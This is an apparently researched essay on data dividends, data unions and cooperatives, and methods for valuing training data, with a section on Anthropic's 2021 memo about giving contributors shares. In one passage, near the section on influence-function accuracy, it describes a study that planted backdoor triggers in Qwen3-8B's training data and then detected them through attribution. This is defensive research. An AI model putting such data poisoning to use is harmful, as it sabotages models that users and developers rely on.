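Yang submitted the court filing, *Brief of Andrew Yang and the Data Dividend Project as Amici Curiae* (Yang, 2020), in November 2020 to support people suing Google. It argued that Californians own their data as property, so a firm that takes the data by deception commits theft, though it conceded that courts had not settled the point. The project then had "tens of thousands" of members, which would be less than 0.3 percent of California's population even if all of them lived there. No payment to them is known.

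### Cooperatives of drivers and patients

Member-owned data cooperatives have lasted longer than these unions, partly because they did not need platforms to pay them. Hays Witt and Matt Schumwinger started Driver's Seat in 2019 for people who drive for Uber, Lyft and delivery firms, according to DRK Foundation's *Driver’s Seat*. Its app connected to those companies' apps, logged drivers' time, miles and pay, and showed each driver which hours, places and companies paid best. The cooperative also sold combined, anonymous data to public transport agencies, which could not easily get such information elsewhere.

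Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) describes how the Driver's Seat cooperative planned to share its proceeds. Colorado's law on such cooperatives guaranteed drivers at least 51 percent of both the profits and the board seats. In 2021 the cooperative's only revenue came from data sales. Orchi's *Driver’s Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers’ Hands* reports that users rose from 2,000 in September 2021 to more than 5,000 by the end of 2022. If the cooperative had made a profit of $100,000 a year, the guaranteed share would have been about $10 a year for each of 5,000 drivers.

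Drivers may have gained much more from the advice. App users reported an average income rise of 13 percent, or $3,900 for someone earning $30,000 a year. That figure deserves some caution because Orchi worked for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the cooperative, and she gives no comparison with similar drivers who did not use the app. Some of the gain would also disappear if every driver had the same advice, because they would all head for the same streets. Still, the figure suggests that data can be worth far more to the people they describe than any buyer would pay for them.

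According to Project Liberty's *What is a data co-op?*, the cooperative proved financially unsustainable and is now part of a research initiative at Princeton University. Its entry in the Platform Co-op Directory, last updated in March 2024, lists its difficulties as finding funding and competing for market share.

In *FairFare*, a related project, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with a Colorado union whose bill on transparency had failed in 2023. Some of its organisers blamed the platforms' lobbyists, who could quote internal figures while the union had only anecdotes and screenshots. The researchers built a tool that collected past trips from drivers' accounts and calculated the "take rate", the share of the passenger's fare that the platform keeps. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed more than 76,000 trips. Organisers told the researchers that the results had helped to shape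 and pass a state law, Senate Bill 24-75, that requires the platforms to disclose more.

Forty-five Colorado drivers could not have hurt Uber by withholding their data, because Uber has millions of other drivers to learn from, but they could describe to legislators how it paid the others. Because each driver's data reveals something about other drivers (a data externality), a small group can produce strong evidence by publishing what it knows, even though a strike of the same size would be useless. The drivers gained disclosure but no money, and the account of their influence comes from the organisers.

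MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health records, gives its members the control over their data that Posner and Weyl wanted for users, but pays them nothing. ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences developed it, and it has operated as a non-profit since 2015. Members pay 40 Swiss francs once to join. An ethics board reviews each request from researchers or drug companies, the members vote on it, and each person then decides whether to share their own records. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute consider this one of the most promising arrangements of its kind.

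### Cents from a browser

Swash, a browser extension, comes closest to a working data union that pays cash. It records which websites members visit, along with details such as age and household income, and sells the data. Marketing Brew's *These groups want to collect your data in exchange for crypto* (2022) reported that Swash had about 250,000 users and $19 million from investors. Swash paid users in its own digital token, then worth about 2.2 cents, and had distributed roughly 1.08 million tokens since it began. Those tokens were worth about $24,000 in total, or just under 10 cents per user.

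The company's head of marketing said that payouts averaged "a few" tokens a month. At four a month, a member would earn about $1.07 a year. At that rate, 1.08 million tokens would pay only about 22,000 people for a year, so the two figures are consistent if most people who installed the extension collected little or nothing.

Facebook earned about $112 a year from each user in the United States and Canada in the late 2010s. A Swash member earning four tokens a month received about 1 percent of that. A data union has much less to sell than Facebook, which sells advertising space and its users' attention as well as the use of their data. Swash had one customer at the time, which it would not name. Marlene Ronstedt, a co-founder of the group behind the software Swash runs on, expected people to join several unions and add up the payments. The software served six other unions, and if all seven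 had paid as much as Swash, a member of every one would have made about $7.50 a year.

People can earn more by viewing advertisements than by selling their data. Brave, a web browser that blocks trackers, pays users up to $5 a month, or $60 a year, if they agree to see its own advertisements. The average may be far lower, but the maximum is more than fifty times what Swash paid. Brave says it has no need to collect much data about the people who see the advertisements. Luke Mulks, one of its executives, dismissed data unions as "lipstick on a pig".

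Swash has since moved towards paying for work. It now describes itself in the Chrome Web Store as an "earning portal", where people collect points for completing tasks, seeing advertisements and giving opinions as well as for browsing. The store shows 70,000 users, but the 2022 figure may include other browsers, so membership may not have fallen by the full difference. Users give up a lot for about a dollar a year, since the extension handles their web history, personal communications and information that identifies them.

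| Scheme | Started | Reported size | Cash per member per year | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch data labor union | 2018 | 1,300 members (2018) | None reported | Demands undecided in August 2018 |
| Data Dividend Project | 2020 | Tens of thousands (2020) | None reported | Supporting a lawsuit against Google in November 2020 |
| Driver's Seat | 2019 | Over 5,000 users (2022) | Share of any profits; none reported | Part of a research initiative |
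| MIDATA | 2015 | Not reported | None; members pay 40 francs once | Operating in 2021 |
| Swash | Before 2022 | 250,000 users (2022) | About $1 at four tokens a month | Operating, with paid tasks |

Gyeonggi Province in South Korea paid a data dividend in 2020, and Brazil's dWallet scheme dates from 2025. Public authorities set up both schemes, so neither shows whether users can force a platform to pay.

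### Why no union has bargained with a platform

None of these organisations became large enough to have bargaining power. Swash, the biggest, had fewer than one member for every 10,000 Facebook users. Most others are tiny. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute surveyed 45 people who ran or studied such schemes, and half of those who answered for a scheme reported 1,000 members or fewer. Most of the schemes relied on grants or investment, and only a quarter reported any earned income. A new union therefore has little to offer its first members beyond a share of a settlement that it cannot win until millions of others have joined.

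*Data Unions*, a note in the California Law Review, argues that the same externality weakens a union that only some people join. A union that guards its members' location data has little to bargain with if their neighbours' union hands such data over freely. The note proposes that everyone in an area belong to the same union, with local units inside a national one, and that data go to the union before any platform can have them.

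This would solve low coverage by making membership compulsory, but it would require a far more drastic law than any of the schemes above has relied on. The note also argues against unions paying wages for data, because payment would encourage people to hand over more. Even a union that bargained hard might therefore leave its members no richer.

The firms already have the data. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl started, argues that no company can afford to pay while its competitors train on the same material for free. A union would therefore need to bargain with most of the industry at once.

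Workers have had trouble getting even a copy of the data firms hold on them. In Britain, Worker Info Exchange used the legal right of access to request drivers' records from the platforms so that it could pool them. According to Calacci and colleagues, the platforms did not comply and the drivers had little legal recourse. Without those records, a union cannot easily tell what its members' data are worth.

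Competition law is the third obstacle. Frederick (2002), in *Antitrust Status of Farmer Cooperatives*, a guide for the US Department of Agriculture, explains that independent businesses break the law if they agree on prices, terms of sale or whom to sell to. Yang wanted a union that could "collectively set a price for the use of their data". If the members count as independent sellers, doing so looks a lot like price-fixing. Registering as a labour union, as Posner and Weyl suggested, avoids this problem only if the law accepts that using Facebook is labour.

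RadicalxChange mostly blames antitrust law, which it says forbids people from organising, or at least makes them too nervous to try. That may well be true of publishers and authors, who have lawyers and valuable works to license. It explains much less about the unions described here, which never attracted enough members to interest a competition authority. An antitrust exemption would not have solved that problem.

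### The farmers' exemption

American farmers faced the same difficulty a century ago. Thousands of small producers sold to a few large buyers and could be taken to court for setting prices together. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 let them form associations to process, handle and market what they grew. These associations let farmers agree on prices, coordinate with other cooperatives and gain a large share of a market. When Frederick wrote, Congress had not changed the act's wording in 80 years.

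The exemption applies only if the association's members are producers and supply most of what it handles. The association must also either give each member one vote or limit its dividends to 8 percent. It may not raise prices unduly, conspire with firms that are not producers, or act merely to crush competitors. MIDATA gives each member one vote, so it would easily meet the voting rule. The rule about producers would be harder to apply because data, unlike a dairy farmer's milk, often have several producers, who may belong to different unions or to none.

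The act only lifts a prohibition. A dairy cooperative can use this freedom because the buyer needs fresh milk every day, but AI companies already have copies of the data. RadicalxChange therefore asks for more than the act gave farmers. It proposes that groups of rights holders could bargain jointly with the large AI developers, and that an arbitrator would impose a binding settlement if the talks stalled. The groups would then no longer need to withhold anything. Arbitration is probably the most important part of the proposal, but it also means that the final price would depend on what the arbitrator considers fair, which the law would leave open.

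Congress has not enacted any of the proposed versions of such an exemption. RadicalxChange proposed a Data Freedom Act in 2020 and sees similar ideas in European data legislation. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, modeled on an Australian code, would let news publishers negotiate as a group with the dominant platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee has approved it more than once with votes from both parties, but the full Senate has never voted on it. The Trump administration's National AI Legislative Framework has since urged Congress to let rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaching antitrust law, but this recommendation does not protect anyone who acts on it.

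Current American proposals would mostly help people other than those Tang and Yang set out to organise. News publishers and other rights holders own material that firms may need permission to copy, and some already receive payments for AI training. People who contribute years of searches and clicks usually hold no copyright in those records. They would gain from an exemption only if the law first gave them a right to license the records, which is close to the property right that Yang's brief asked the California court to recognise.

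## Payment by measured contribution: what simulations found

The data unions and pilots had so little money to divide that nobody had to work out exactly what each member's records were worth. A bigger dividend would raise that question. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues proposed paying people according to how much their data improve a model. Computer scientists call measuring that improvement "data valuation". In 2019 Vincent and colleagues simulated dividends paid this way.

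### How to measure one person's contribution

The most direct way to measure a record's marginal value is to remove it, train the model again and see how much worse the model gets. Researchers judge this by the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, on test examples kept out of training. This method, called leave-one-out, takes a great deal of computing, because a dataset of 420,000 records needs 420,000 extra training runs.

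Influence functions estimate the same quantity without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. During training, each record pushes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in the direction that would reduce the loss on that record. When training finishes, the pushes from all the records roughly cancel out. If one record disappears, the parameters settle at a slightly different point, and the loss on a test example changes by about:

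change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × g(test) · H⁻¹ · g(record)

Here n is the number of records, and g is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves around the finished model. The flatter the loss is there, the further the parameters can move when a record is removed. A positive result means that the loss would rise without the record, so the record was helping.

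Leave-one-out has another flaw, which faster computers would not fix. Suppose A and B hold the same record, worth $10 to a firm that needs only one copy, and C holds a different record, also worth $10. The three records are worth $20 together. If A leaves, the firm still has B's copy, so A gets nothing under leave-one-out. B gets nothing for the same reason, and C gets $10. The firm keeps the other $10, although it would lose that money if A and B both left.

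The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1953, and Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training records in *Data Shapley* (2019). Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and credit each with whatever they add on arrival. Then average over every possible order. A arrives before B in half the orders and adds $10, and in the other half adds nothing, so A gets $5. B also gets $5 and C gets $10. The formula for contributor i is:

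φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other contributors. |S| is the number of people in the group, V(S) is what their data are worth together, and ! means factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). A has four such groups. A adds $10 to the empty group, which has a weight of 1/3, and $10 to C alone, which has a weight of 1/6. A adds nothing to the two groups that include B. The total is $3.33 plus $1.67, or $5.

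Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, recommend paying by Shapley value because no other payment scheme has all four of its properties. It shares out the whole value, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to those who never add anything, and makes the payment for several tasks equal the sum of the payments for each.

Choosing between the two rules means choosing between marginal and average value. In the hypothetical model with a million interchangeable contributors and a value of $6 million, leave-one-out pays 43 cents each and the Shapley value pays $6. Paying $6 each leaves nothing for the firm. *Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) suggests that the calculation could include the firm as one more participant. In the example of A, B and C, data are worthless without a firm to use them, so the firm would get $11.67 of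 the $20, C would get $5, and A and B would get $1.67 each. In the million-contributor model, including the firm would give it about $5.57 million and reduce each contributor's payment from $6 to 43 cents. The formula does not determine whether the firm should be included.

### Groups, copies and unions

Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because the number of possible groups doubles with each new contributor. Bax found shortcuts for two simple kinds of decision rule, but there are none like them for neural networks. The first rule sorts cases into bins and decides each case by what usually happened to earlier cases in its bin. Records in the same bin with the same outcome are interchangeable, so a few calculations per bin are enough for all contributors. The second rule takes a vote among the most similar past cases, and computing the values for each decision takes little longer than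 sorting the records.

Bax also warned that paying for data encourages people to submit false records or copies with small changes. Under the Shapley value, if A and B hold the same record and A submits it twice, each of the three copies is worth $3.33, so A gets $6.67 and B's payment falls from $5 to $3.33. The Owen value, which Bax uses for people or organisations that supply many records, prevents this. It groups each supplier's records, puts the groups in random order, and then does the same with the records within each group. A's two copies count as one party, so A and B get $5 each. This works only if the firm knows that both copies came from A, which it may not know if A used two accounts.

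The same rule would pay members of a data union less than outsiders. Suppose half of the million contributors form a union and the rest stay separate. With Shapley values, everyone would get $6. With Owen values, union members would get about $1.20 each and outsiders about $10.80. Early arrivals earn the most because each new record adds less than the one before, and the union counts as one party alongside half a million outsiders, so it almost never arrives early. In a strike, by contrast, a union gains from its size. Payment by Owen values would reward people for staying out of a union, unless everyone else had joined one of similar size.

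### The 2019 simulations

Vincent and colleagues used influence functions because retraining for every record would have taken too long. They chose ten datasets, ranging from 242 to 420,000 training records, and in each case the model had to sort examples into categories. Four datasets concerned finance, including one used to predict whether an adult has a high income, and two concerned medicine. Three contained text, either emails to check for spam or Yelp and Amazon reviews to sort by sentiment. The last contained small pictures of clothing.

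They trained two types of model on nine of the datasets. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability, and a support vector machine draws a boundary between the categories. On the clothing pictures they trained a convolutional neural network, a type of model designed for images. They then estimated how much each training record had raised or lowered the loss on test data.

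A record can make a model worse, and nobody expects a dividend to send people a bill. The researchers therefore tried four rules for turning influence into payments of zero or more:

- Shift adds the same amount to every score, so that the most harmful record gets zero, and pays in proportion to the result.
- Absolute value ignores the sign, so a harmful record earns as much as an equally helpful one. The reasoning is that a harmful record can teach developers something, as when a handwritten 7 with a bar through it shows that a model confuses 7s with 1s.
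- Clipping pays nothing for harmful records and pays for helpful ones in proportion to their effect.
- Binning pays records at or above the median twice as much as those below it.

A hypothetical group of 100 people shows how much these rules differ. One person's data improve the model greatly (+100), and another's harm it by the same amount (−100). The data of 49 people help slightly (+1 each), those of 48 harm slightly (−1 each), and one person's have no effect. The pool is $100, so the average payment is $1.

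| Rule | Big helper | Each small helper | No effect | Each small harmer | Big harmer | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | $2.00 | $1.01 | $1.00 | $0.99 | $0 | 2 |
| Binning | $1.33 | $1.33 | $0.67 | $0.67 | $0.67 | 17 |
| Absolute value | $33.67 | $0.34 | $0 | $0.34 | $33.67 | 66 |
| Clipping | $67.11 | $0.67 | $0 | $0 | $0 | 83 |

Clipping concentrates the money because most records have almost no effect and a few have a large one. In the example, half the people get nothing, and the rest share the pool in proportion to effects that differ a hundredfold. Shifting adds 100 to everyone's score, so people who scored +1 and −1 get almost the same payment.

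The real datasets followed the same pattern. Where each person supplied one record, the shift rule produced low Gini values for every task and model. Under absolute value and clipping, some values were around 80, compared with 39.1 for incomes in the United States and 25.9 in Finland. On the income dataset, where payments averaged $1 a person, a small group earned $25 to $50 each under some rules.

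The Yelp and Amazon reviews were different because some people had written many of them. Even shift gave very unequal dividends there, almost exactly as unequal as a flat fee per review. Shift pays nearly the same for every record, so someone with 100 reviews gets about 100 times as much as someone with one. Absolute value and clipping made the inequality worse. When the researchers instead added up each person's influence before applying shift, the Gini index never rose above 1.6. A person's helpful and harmful reviews partly cancel out, and shift then adds the same amount per person, however many reviews they wrote.

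The most equal rules are also the ones that make the least use of the measurements. Summing and shifting pays the writer of 100 reviews about as much as the writer of one, which is close to an equal payment per person. Vincent and colleagues note that shift is hard to distinguish from a fixed amount per record. They cite a theorem by Jia and colleagues that equal shares come close to the measured values for a broad class of learning methods, called stable. A state with no access to a company's models could therefore get nearly the same result by paying a flat amount, without computing influence functions.

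### Who gains from the measurements

Three of the datasets recorded people's age and sex, and one of those also recorded race. The researchers compared groups' median payments using logistic regression, where influence estimates are most accurate. They applied a rule of thumb from American employment law, checking whether one group's median was below 80 percent of another's. In each of the three datasets, at least one payment rule failed this test for every characteristic recorded.

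Under absolute value, the median man in the income dataset received 2.5 times as much as the median woman. In a German credit dataset, people under 40 received 1.5 times as much as older people. On average, the lower median was 24 percent of the higher one under clipping, 56 percent under absolute value and 70 percent under binning. Under shift, the medians were equal. Binning pays only two amounts, so its average of 70 percent means that one group's median was double the other's in roughly six out of ten comparisons.

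Most of the records describe people, so payments depend on characteristics such as age or marital status, which people can't change to earn more. These gaps therefore don't come from one group working harder, and Vincent and colleagues question whether "merit" is the right word for this. Their objection is weaker for text that people chose to write.

Bax had expected something similar for advertising, where data about people who resemble big spenders seem likely to be worth more. He also thought a firm might need to pay more to groups who guard their privacy, because it would otherwise have too little data about them.

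### How accurate the estimates were

Koh and Liang had tested influence functions mainly on the most influential records. A dividend requires a value for everyone's data, so Vincent and colleagues took 100 random records from each task, retrained the models without them and compared the true change in loss with the influence-function estimate. The average correlation was 0.93 for logistic regression, 0.63 for support vector machines and 0.24 for the neural network, though it was 0.79 for the network's 50 most influential records.

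A correlation of 0.24 is very weak, and such estimates account for about 6 percent (0.24 squared) of the variation in true values. Most people whose data trained the neural network would have received payments determined largely by noise. Binning limits the effect of these errors, because an error can at most halve or double someone's payment, whereas under clipping it can determine whether they receive nothing or a large sum.

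The simulations used small models from 2019. The only neural network classified pictures of clothes, and none of the models generated text. The results show that the payment rule can matter more than the measurements, but not what a dividend from a chatbot would look like.

Vincent and Hecht (2023), in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, returned to the question with Beta Shapley, a version of the Shapley value that lets the designer emphasise what a record adds to either a small or a large group of others. They ran it mostly on artificial data, again with logistic regression. The most valuable record added 7.34 percentage points of accuracy when they emphasised groups of about 25 records, but only 0.7 when they emphasised groups of about 175. Both figures are valid, because a record adds more accuracy to a model that has seen little other data. Emphasising large groups also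 made payments more unequal.

They illustrated a weakness of the shift rule with two people, Alice and Bob, whose data are worth 0.1 and 0.2, so Bob should get twice as much as Alice. If Chen joins with a value of −0.1, the rule adds 0.1 to everyone's value, and Bob gets only 1.5 times as much. When Di joins with −0.2, the ratio falls to 1.33. Other people's bad data therefore change how much Bob earns relative to Alice, even though neither has done anything different.

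Vincent and Hecht also simulated payments averaging $2,000 to American households. They measured the effect with the Hoover index, the share of all income that would have to change hands to make incomes equal. Equal payments of $2,000 lowered the index by 0.7 percentage points, and payments of $4,000 to each household in the poorer half lowered it by 1.4 points. Payments by data value could often match the 1.4-point reduction if poorer households held the valuable data, but they could raise inequality if richer households did. The researchers think richer households are more likely to hold it, because technology often works worse for marginalised groups. The designer would influence the outcome by choosing the test examples, since a test set about the problems of poor households would make those households' data more valuable.

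### Valuing records in large language models

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is infeasible. The usual way to avoid testing every group of contributors is to sample. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a method that adds contributors in 64 random orders and retrains a small stand-in model. With 1,000 contributors, that could still require up to 64,000 training runs, and a person's value to the stand-in may differ from their value to the real model.

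*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining. A model learns through many small steps, each using a batch of records. The method calculates every record's Shapley value for each step and adds up the values over the run. For one step, the simplest estimate multiplies the size of the step by how closely the record's gradient aligns with the gradient of a validation example, which the developer chooses to measure progress. This calculation took hardly any extra time. A more accurate version, which also accounts for how records in the same batch affect one another, took about twice as long as ordinary training.

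The choice of version affects payment because the simple one treats records in a batch as independent, so within one step it would credit both A and B with the full value of the record they share. Only the slower version spreads that value among the copies.

In a test on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, about 16 percent of the texts used from the Pile, a public text collection, had a negative value, even though the Pile's makers had already filtered it. Without those texts, the model reached the same loss in about 25 percent fewer training steps. A firm therefore has a reason to measure the value of data whether or not it pays anyone for it. A dividend that used clipping would pay nothing for about one text in six.

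Wang and colleagues also took a Wikipedia article about a musician and had GPT-4 write a story on a similar topic that shared almost no wording with it. Among about 320,000 training texts, their method ranked the original article about 142nd to 146th in value for predicting such a story, while matching by words ranked it around 20,900th. They conclude that contributors deserve payment even when a model's output does not resemble their work. The experiment supports the idea that influence goes beyond copying, but more than 140 other texts ranked above the article, so it does not show that one article earned very much.

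Influence functions also now need fewer computing resources. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calls the original form intractable for large language models, and researchers now compress each record's gradient. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used up to 20 times less storage than an earlier compressed method and applied theirs to models with up to 70 billion parameters. But their largest training set had 3.8 million examples, while leading models learn from billions of documents. *Influcoder* (2026) points out that these methods need a separate gradient for every example, so the resources required grow with the dataset.

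The estimates have become less expensive to produce, but they are still unreliable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites four studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. They work much better for finding a few records with a strong effect. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted examples in the training data of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with 8 billion parameters, so that certain triggers made it give a chosen wrong answer. The triggers worked 80.9 percent of the time. After the researchers removed the 10 percent of examples that their best method flagged and trained the model again, the triggers worked about 5 percent of the time. This fits the 2019 finding of a good match for the most influential records and a poor one for the rest. Finding the most influential records is enough for a developer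 looking for sabotage, but a dividend also has to pay for the others.

### Rankings that depend on the question

Some of the disagreement between methods would remain even if every calculation were exact. Li, Zhao and colleagues showed this with a simple image classifier for which they could compute the true effects. The rankings differed depending on whether they removed a record or gave it extra weight, and on how they measured the model's behaviour.

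Researchers working with Qwen3-8B looked for two kinds of bad training example, those with wrong answers and those with mismatched explanations. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection, methods that tracked the model's answer scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding wrong answers, while methods that tracked its explanation scored between 0.11 and 0.13. For mismatched explanations, one method scored 0.596 when it tracked the explanation and 0.242 when it tracked the answer. A firm that paid people for improving a chatbot's answers would therefore reward different contributors from one that paid for improving its explanations. A chatbot does thousands of tasks, and someone would have to decide how much each counts toward payment.

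Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, using five datasets. Each method relied on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate program that judges similarity of meaning, or counts of shared words. Methods based on the same kind of information agreed moderately well, but the rankings from gradient methods had a negligible correlation with those from methods that judge similarity of meaning.

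Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's rankings could be used to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only for methods of the same kind. Across kinds, it passed 65 percent only between word-counting and similarity of meaning. They did not test which method was right, so one may be much better than the others. But they warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. In a data dividend, a company deciding whom to pay could do this, and contributors who suspected it would have no agreed standard to appeal to.

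Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that outsiders can't check the results because commercial services do not disclose their training data. They call the problem of tracing outputs to data "still largely unsolved". They add that the need for credit and the right tracing method depend on the use. A common fact such as the colour of grass needs no credit, but a newspaper's discovery does. Searching for matching words may trace the discovery to its source, but not a writer's style.

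Measurement looks more promising for new data that a firm buys from known sellers. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) priced human annotators' data by how much it improved open-source models at tasks such as mathematics and medical diagnosis (*Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*). In their experiments, sellers earned more, and buyers got more performance per dollar because good annotators stayed in the market. Paying for old posts and articles offers no such gain, because people have already written them.

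Vincent and Hecht recommend valuing groups. If everyone in California joined one of ten data coalitions, leave-one-out would need ten experiments and an exact Shapley calculation would need 1,024, whatever the number of people. Payments in their simulations also stayed fairly equal with only a few large coalitions. Each coalition would have to divide its money among its members, who could vote on a rule instead of relying on estimates. Even 1,024 full training runs of a leading model would cost far too much, so the calculation would still require smaller models or a shortcut. California's designers avoided individual payments, while others have tried to price whole sources such as books or code.

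## Shares in the model: Anthropic's 2021 memo and pricing by source

Vincent and Hecht simulated cash dividends. Two years before they published, staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had discussed paying contributors in shares. In the summer of 2021, a few months after the company's founding, an internal memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" circulated among its leaders. It became public through *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books the company had used. In its *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on requests to seal documents in the case. By March 2026, advocates of data payments were quoting the memo.

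### What the memo proposed

According to RadicalxChange, the memo's author began by complaining that a few large companies use the labour of many people to train AI, keep the profits and in the long run make that labour obsolete. The author predicted that if nothing changed, AI companies would become more unpopular but keep taking the data, creators would try to wall off their work, and governments would crack down, probably on AI in general. RadicalxChange thinks all three are now happening. The third is the least clear, because RadicalxChange cites a White House recommendation to let rights holders bargain together, which is much milder than a crackdown.

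The author proposed instead to give data producers a fraction of the profits from the model they had helped to train. The company would treat the model as a kind of corporation, and contributors would hold shares in proportion to what they had put in. The author called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Companies would grant the shares voluntarily at first, and the author expected the practice to become a norm and eventually a legal right.

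Accounts of who wrote the memo conflict. RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity*, from March 2026, credits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The foundation's later essay on AI ownership says the author is unknown and that Amodei, his co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones wrote notes in the margins. An article by Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez attributes the documents to Olah and Amodei. The later essay is probably the most reliable, since it separates the author from the people who commented. All three come from Weyl or the foundation he started, which has an interest in showing that a leading AI company once agreed with him.

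The margin notes suggest that senior people took the idea seriously. Amodei thought such an arrangement might emerge anyway, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony", and that proposing it at the start could avoid this. Jones compared data to farming and forestry, where many suppliers provide an essential input and the structure of the market stops any one buyer from taking all the value. But notes on a memo at a company a few months old don't show that it ever planned to pay anyone.

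RadicalxChange prefers shares to cash or a basic income because a government can withdraw a benefit when it becomes inconvenient, while taking property from an owner is harder. It also argues that shares would give their holders a reason to support AI and creators a reason to make their work available. The first argument depends on the last stage of the memo's plan, when the shares become a legal right. Until then, a company that grants shares for one model can decline to grant them for the next.

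The value of the shares also depends on what they are in. A company usually replaces its best model within a year or so, and a share in a retired model pays nothing. A share in the company would keep its value as long as the company did well. A share of profits is worth little while a company spends more than it earns. A $40 stake also gives someone no more reason to write well than $40 in cash.

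Profit sharing also would not address the memo's whole complaint, which was partly that AI makes people's labour obsolete. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents an economic model in which giving creators part of the revenue from AI can make displacement worse. If payment persuades more creators to contribute, the AI improves and competes more strongly with the work they sell directly. Creators may still be better off, but they would depend more on their share of the AI revenue.

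### Why no company adopted it

No AI company has introduced such a plan or publicly proposed one. RadicalxChange blames competitors that train on data without paying for it, an obstacle data unions also face. It quotes Amodei as saying that the arrangement "might not work itself out due to collective action problems or blunt government action".

This explanation fits an upfront price for data better than it fits the memo's plan. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) concludes that only the wealthiest companies could afford even modest rates. A rule requiring upfront payment could therefore strengthen the firms it was meant to restrain. The paper suggests revenue sharing as an alternative. A share of profits is easier still on a small company, because a company without profits owes nothing and doesn't have to raise its prices to pay.

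A profit share makes it harder to raise money. Suppose investors expect $3 billion in profit from a $10 billion investment. If the company has promised a fifth of its profit to contributors, investors would get $2.4 billion, and some of them would prefer a rival that had promised nothing. The company could then buy less computing and would train a weaker model. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) models a market in which a small lead in capability lets a company set a price its rivals can't match and take nearly all the customers. Even a modest handicap could put a company out of business in such a market, so a company would want every competitor to be bound by the same rule before it agreed to share its profit.

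Anthropic also has a legal reason not to volunteer payment to everyone whose work it used. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public defends its training as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Offering payment might make it harder to persuade a judge that none was owed.

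### How large data's share is

Under the memo's plan, someone must decide how many shares the contributors get and how to divide them. Weyl and Castro Fernandez argue in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need* that AI companies already produce the figures for both decisions whenever they train a model. Scaling laws, combined with economic theory, show what part of a model's value comes from its data. The data mixture, which is the proportions in which the company blends its sources, determines how that part is divided among them. If a company gives journalism more weight than social media comments, journalism is worth more to it, and the weights indicate how much more.

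As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is worth $10 billion and data account for 20 percent of that, or $2 billion. If books make up 30 percent of the mixture, their authors and publishers receive $600 million, or 6 percent of the shares in the model. This calculation doesn't require retraining the model, unlike Vincent and Hecht's method for coalitions.

The 20 percent is harder to obtain than it looks. In the best-known scaling law, which Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, use as their starting point, a model's error is:

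error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens, which are words or word fragments. E is the error that remains no matter how large N and D become, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to test runs. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so a company with a fixed computing budget that adds 1 percent more text must make its model about 1 percent smaller.

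One candidate is the competitive rule, which pays each input according to what its last unit adds. A company with unlimited text will keep adding it until the gain from training on more text exactly cancels the loss from a smaller model. At that point one more token adds nothing, so the rule pays nothing for data. The Shapley value instead gives data and computing half each, or $5 billion, if they are the only two inputs, because the model is worthless if either is missing. The same scaling law is therefore compatible with any payment between zero and $5 billion, and the amount depends mostly on the choice of economic theory.

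Turning error into dollars is difficult for reasons besides the lack of a reliable rule. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that the usual economic models of production and growth don't include data as a separate input, so they provide no accepted formula. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) adds that scaling laws value data only by size and ignore what is distinctive about them. Under a given law, a trillion tokens of advertising copy count as much as a trillion tokens of textbooks.

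If data are paid according to what the last unit adds, they earn something once they are scarce. Good books are more likely to be scarce than web pages, which leads to the problem with the second step.

### Dividing the share among sources

Suppose a company trains on two sources, and performance follows a formula common in economics:

performance = books^0.3 × web^0.7

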